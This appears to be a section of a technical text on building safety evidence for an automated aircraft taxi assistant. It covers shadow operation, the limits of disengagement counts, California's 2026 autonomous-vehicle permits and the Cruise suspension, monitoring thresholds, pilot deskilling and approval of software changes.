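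Suppose pilots have supervised 200,000 taxi movements, which is enough to estimate how often most events occur. The assistant has encountered about 200 obstacles, so the true frequency is probably between 0.87 and 1.15 per 1,000 movements. The monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) has raised about 4,000 false alarms, so the applicant knows the false alarm rate to within about 3%. If low sun on wet ground turns out to make up 8% of movements instead of the assumed 5%, the applicant can correct every calculation that used the 5%.

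The record provides much weaker evidence about misses. If the assistant missed none of the 200 obstacles, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1.5%. Version C needs a miss rate of 0.3% to match version A without a backup, and showing that would take 1,000 obstacles with no misses. Only about ten of the 200 obstacles appeared in low sun on wet ground, so a miss rate of 26% would still be plausible in those conditions.

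A finding of no misses also depends on how misses were counted. Pilots can report only the misses they noticed, so the applicant needs an independent record of obstacles, such as radar recordings reviewed afterwards. If the assistant misses 1% of obstacles, a complete record of 200 obstacles would show no misses only 13% of the time, but a record from a second camera that overlooks 80% of the assistant's misses would show none 67% of the time.

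When a pilot intervenes, supervised use can't show what would have happened otherwise. Suppose pilots braked before the assistant did at 40 of the 200 obstacles. The assistant might have braked a second later every time, or never. If the applicant treats all 40 as unknown, the miss rate in this sample could be anything from 0 to 20%. Leaving them out would make the assistant look better than it is, because pilots tend to step in when a situation looks dangerous, so the other 160 obstacles were probably easier.

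Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, used a simulator to fill this gap. Its report to California for the period up to November 2015 listed 69 occasions when a test driver took over for safety. Simulated replays suggested that the car would have hit something in 13 of them, including two involving traffic cones. Such estimates depend on how the simulated road users behave. For the taxi assistant, engineers can replay the recorded images through the detector only up to the moment when the pilot braked, because later images show the approach as the pilot changed it.

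### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, engineers run the system on live sensor data and record its decisions, but the vehicle doesn't carry them out. Hospitals call the same arrangement a silent trial. EASA asks for a similar overlap period when an AI system enters service in pilot training, so that people can validate its performance.

To test version C this way, pilots taxi by hand without seeing the assistant's output. The computer logs each obstacle the assistant detects, each command it would have given and each alert it would have sent. Reviewers then compare the log with the independent record and count the misses, late detections and needless stops.

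Shadow operation adds little risk because pilots never see the assistant's output and so can't come to rely on it. The applicant can therefore collect data at night or in low sun before anyone has approved the assistant for those conditions. Another 800,000 movements in shadow operation would bring the total to about 1,000 obstacles, enough to show a miss rate of 0.3% or lower if the assistant missed none.

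That total counts only if the software stayed the same. With four versions over the million movements, each would have met about 250 obstacles, enough to show only that its miss rate is below 1.2%. The applicant can run the final version on all the recorded images that engineers haven't used to improve it, since what it detects in a recording doesn't depend on who was driving.

Shadow operation also helps to plan the control room. The earlier queueing model assumed that alerts arrive at random. A log from the whole fleet shows when they would have arrived, including the afternoon when fog came in and every aircraft would have sent an alert within minutes.

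Shadow operation is weakest as evidence where the system's own actions would change what happens next. If the assistant would have slowed for a bird 200 metres back, it would have reached the next junction later and met different traffic, so comparison with the actual drive is not valid until the two paths match again. Shadow operation therefore gives good evidence of how well the system detects things, but poor evidence of how well it drives. An applicant still needs track tests or supervised movements to assess braking and steering.

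### Why counts of interventions mislead

A simple way to judge progress is to count how often the supervisor has to step in. For years California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements, the occasions when the test driver took over for safety or the technology failed and handed back control.

In the reports for 2019, the Chinese technology company Baidu had six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one per 18,050 miles. Waymo had 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one per 13,200. News reports ranked Baidu first. But the 95% interval for a count of six runs from about 2 to 13, so Baidu's true rate could have been between one per 8,300 miles and one per 49,000. A year earlier, Baidu had reported one every 206 miles. An almost ninetyfold gain in a year more likely reflects a change in where the cars drove or what the company counted than an improvement in the software.

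Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, both criticised the measure at the time. Cruise's Kyle Vogt argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that it poorly indicated whether a car was safe enough to drive alone. Both companies were criticising a test of their own products, but they ranked near the top, so they had little to gain from discrediting it.

The taxi assistant shows a more basic problem with intervention counts: they fall, and so look better, as supervision gets worse. The assistant misses 10 obstacles per million movements. Pilots who correct 40% of the misses would record four interventions, very attentive pilots would record nearly ten, and pilots who had stopped looking out would record none. A company under pressure to lower the count might encourage its pilots to wait a little longer before taking over.

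California's 2026 rules drop the disengagement count. The *Order to Adopt* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which contains the rules, requires monthly reports of each time a test driver took over because of a system failure. Companies must report these takeovers whatever their simulations predict would have happened without them. They still have to decide whether a takeover was a response to a failure, so they keep some of their old discretion.

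The new reports on hard braking depend less on judgement. On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, a company must report each time the automated system brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by 3 m/s or more. It must also report what the system identified as the reason for braking, or that the system recognised no object. These reports can reveal unnecessary braking, but if the system fails to detect a pedestrian and doesn't brake, there is no report.

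### California's three permits

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs three permits in order. The figures below are for ordinary light vehicles.

| Permit | Main evidence required first | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Tests in controlled conditions that resemble each ODD; a safety case | A test driver in the driver's seat |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 autonomous miles with a driver; reports of system failures, collisions and hard braking; a fuller safety case | Remote staff |
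| Deployment | 50,000 more miles without a driver; a finding that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" | Remote staff, or a driver at SAE Level 3 |

Companies must drive the first 50,000 miles throughout the intended operational design domain. For heavy trucks, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the requirement as 500,000 miles at each stage, though the testing rules in the *Order to Adopt* require 250,000 miles with a driver. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

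Ten of the safety case's 14 required elements apply at every stage. The other four apply only to driverless testing and deployment, and cover the operational design domain, remote operations, first responders, and misuse by passengers or owners. The company must report the average and maximum delay between the car and its remote assistants, and show that the operation is robust to those delays. A version C applicant would need much the same evidence.

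Meeting the mileage requirement shows little about a car's crash rate. After 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the true injury-crash rate could still be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark in Waymo's comparison. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that no other state sets a fixed number of test miles, and that research like RAND's suggests far more would be needed to prove safety. The miles are still useful for finding frequent faults. A car that brakes for no reason every 5,000 miles will do so about ten times in 50,000.

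Much therefore depends on how well the DMV evaluates the safety case, which it may do with outside experts. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules leave "unreasonable risk" undefined. That gives the DMV discretion to refuse a weak case, but an applicant can't tell in advance what evidence will be enough.

### Waymo went up the stages and Cruise was sent back

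Waymo received California's first permit for testing without a driver in October 2018, and Cruise received its own in October 2020. Both gained deployment permits in September 2021. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed both to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Waymo continued to expand, and its crash record is described earlier.

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, citing the risk to the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. On 2 October a car with a human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then wrongly registered the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown it the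 part of the video with the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

The DMV left the permit for testing with a driver in place, so Cruise could still operate under supervision after the suspension. Cruise paused its other driverless cars and recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The fault concerned what Cruise's car did after a collision. A test driver would normally take over then, so supervised miles were very unlikely to reveal it, however many Cruise drove. An applicant for version C should look for similar gaps by listing everything a pilot does after something goes wrong and staging those situations without a pilot. For example, after the assistant bumps a cart, a pilot would keep the brakes on until someone had looked under the aircraft.

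Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can take the intermediate step of cutting a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or of requiring a test driver in the car under certain conditions. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem.

### Monitoring after approval

EASA wants applicants to plan for monitoring before a system enters service. Objective SA-02 requires them to identify the data they will record to monitor the system's safety. The data should reveal worsening trends and show whether design assumptions, such as the expected mix of weather in the ODD, still hold. Under SA-03, applicants define the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, because a company that sets a threshold after seeing poor results could easily choose one it already meets.

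Version C's backup radar records each time it stops the aircraft for a real obstacle that the assistant missed, and the number of these stops is a useful metric. Suppose the fleet makes 250,000 movements a quarter and meets 250 obstacles. If the assistant misses 1% of them and the radar catches 80% of those misses, there should be about two such stops a quarter. The table shows the results for different thresholds.

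| Radar stops that trigger action | Chance of a false trigger in a quarter | Chance of a trigger if the assistant's miss rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 85% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 55% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 26% |

No single threshold is good at both detecting a higher miss rate and avoiding false alarms. An applicant could respond to four stops by reviewing the recordings and slowing the fleet, and to six by putting pilots back in charge of monitoring. A threshold of six has an 80% chance of detecting a tripled miss rate within two quarters. The count of stops is only a lower limit on misses, because it excludes obstacles that the radar also overlooks.

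Near misses provide more data than misses. Each of the 250 obstacles provides a measurement of how far away it was when the assistant first detected it, and a steady fall in that distance would be a warning long before a collision.

Reports from outsiders are valuable because the manufacturer doesn't control them. Since July 2026, California police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the incident as dangerous. Companies testing without a driver must also report each car that gets stuck in a traffic lane and has to be driven or towed away. The report includes how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. Reports like these would have recorded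 much of what went wrong in the San Francisco power cut.

### Whether people can still take the task back

A plan to return to supervised operation works only if someone can still supervise. Pilots who rarely taxi without the assistant may get worse at it, and an airline may no longer schedule enough pilots to supervise.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, but they had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Taxi pilots might similarly still steer and brake well but get worse at searching the taxiway for obstacles, the skill the safety case depends on.

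Doctors may lose some of their unaided skill within months of starting to use AI. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the centres also did many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, so fatigue or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

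Under EASA's objective ET-08, applicants should work out which skills users need to keep, provide practice in a controlled environment and test proficiency at the end of the training. They should do more at Level 2B than at 2A. Pilots using the taxi assistant need such practice even if nobody plans to remove it, because under the repaired safety case for version B it is switched off in low sun on wet ground. Pilots must then taxi without it in difficult conditions. If their unaided miss rate had risen from 2% to 5%, they would miss 2.5 instead of 1 of the 50 obstacles encountered in those conditions per million movements.

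Having some pilots taxi without the assistant every year, as suggested earlier, would reveal a decline in skill only if the airline had measured a baseline before introducing the assistant. For version C, the airline would also need enough people who still taxi regularly to cover the fleet if every aircraft returned to supervision on the same day.

### Approving changes to the software

An approved detector will soon change, because developers will want to fix the misses that monitoring finds. Each fix produces a system that nobody has yet tested in service.

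In California, a company testing cars without a driver needs a permit modification for seven kinds of change, including a different SAE level, a new type of road or area, different hours, and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. A new software version isn't on the list, so the permit limits where and when a car drives more tightly than it limits the car's software. Companies do have to tell the DMV which version their test cars run, and California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that this lets the department track risks by version.

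Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise some changes to medical device software in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

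A plan for the taxi assistant might allow retraining on images from new airports, provided that the retrained detector misses no more obstacles than the old one in any listed condition, on test images that the engineers have never used. The FDA expects changes made under a plan to keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer couldn't use a plan to turn software that assists a radiologist into software that diagnoses alone. The same limit would suit the taxi assistant. Moving from version B to version C changes who catches the errors, so it should need a new approval even if the software is identical.

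Smaller changes can also affect people, so a better detector doesn't guarantee a better team. Suppose an update halves the assistant's misses in version A. If pilots used to miss 30% of the cases the assistant missed and now miss more than 60%, the team misses more than before.

| Change | Repeat the detector tests? | Repeat tests with pilots? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster computer, same outputs | Yes, on the new hardware | Only if alerts arrive at a different time |
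| Retraining that removes some misses | Yes | Not if the remaining misses resemble those in the pilot trial |
| Retraining that moves the misses, say from tow bars to people | Yes | Yes, with the new misses |
| New warning sound or display | No | Yes |
| Far fewer false alarms | Yes | Yes, to check whether pilots now rely on it more |

The change in the third row is the easiest to overlook because the overall miss rate may stay the same. Engineers can find it by running the old and new detectors on the same recorded obstacles and listing those that only the new one misses. If pilots in the original trial never faced obstacles of that kind, the trial no longer supports the claim about how many of the detector's misses pilots correct.
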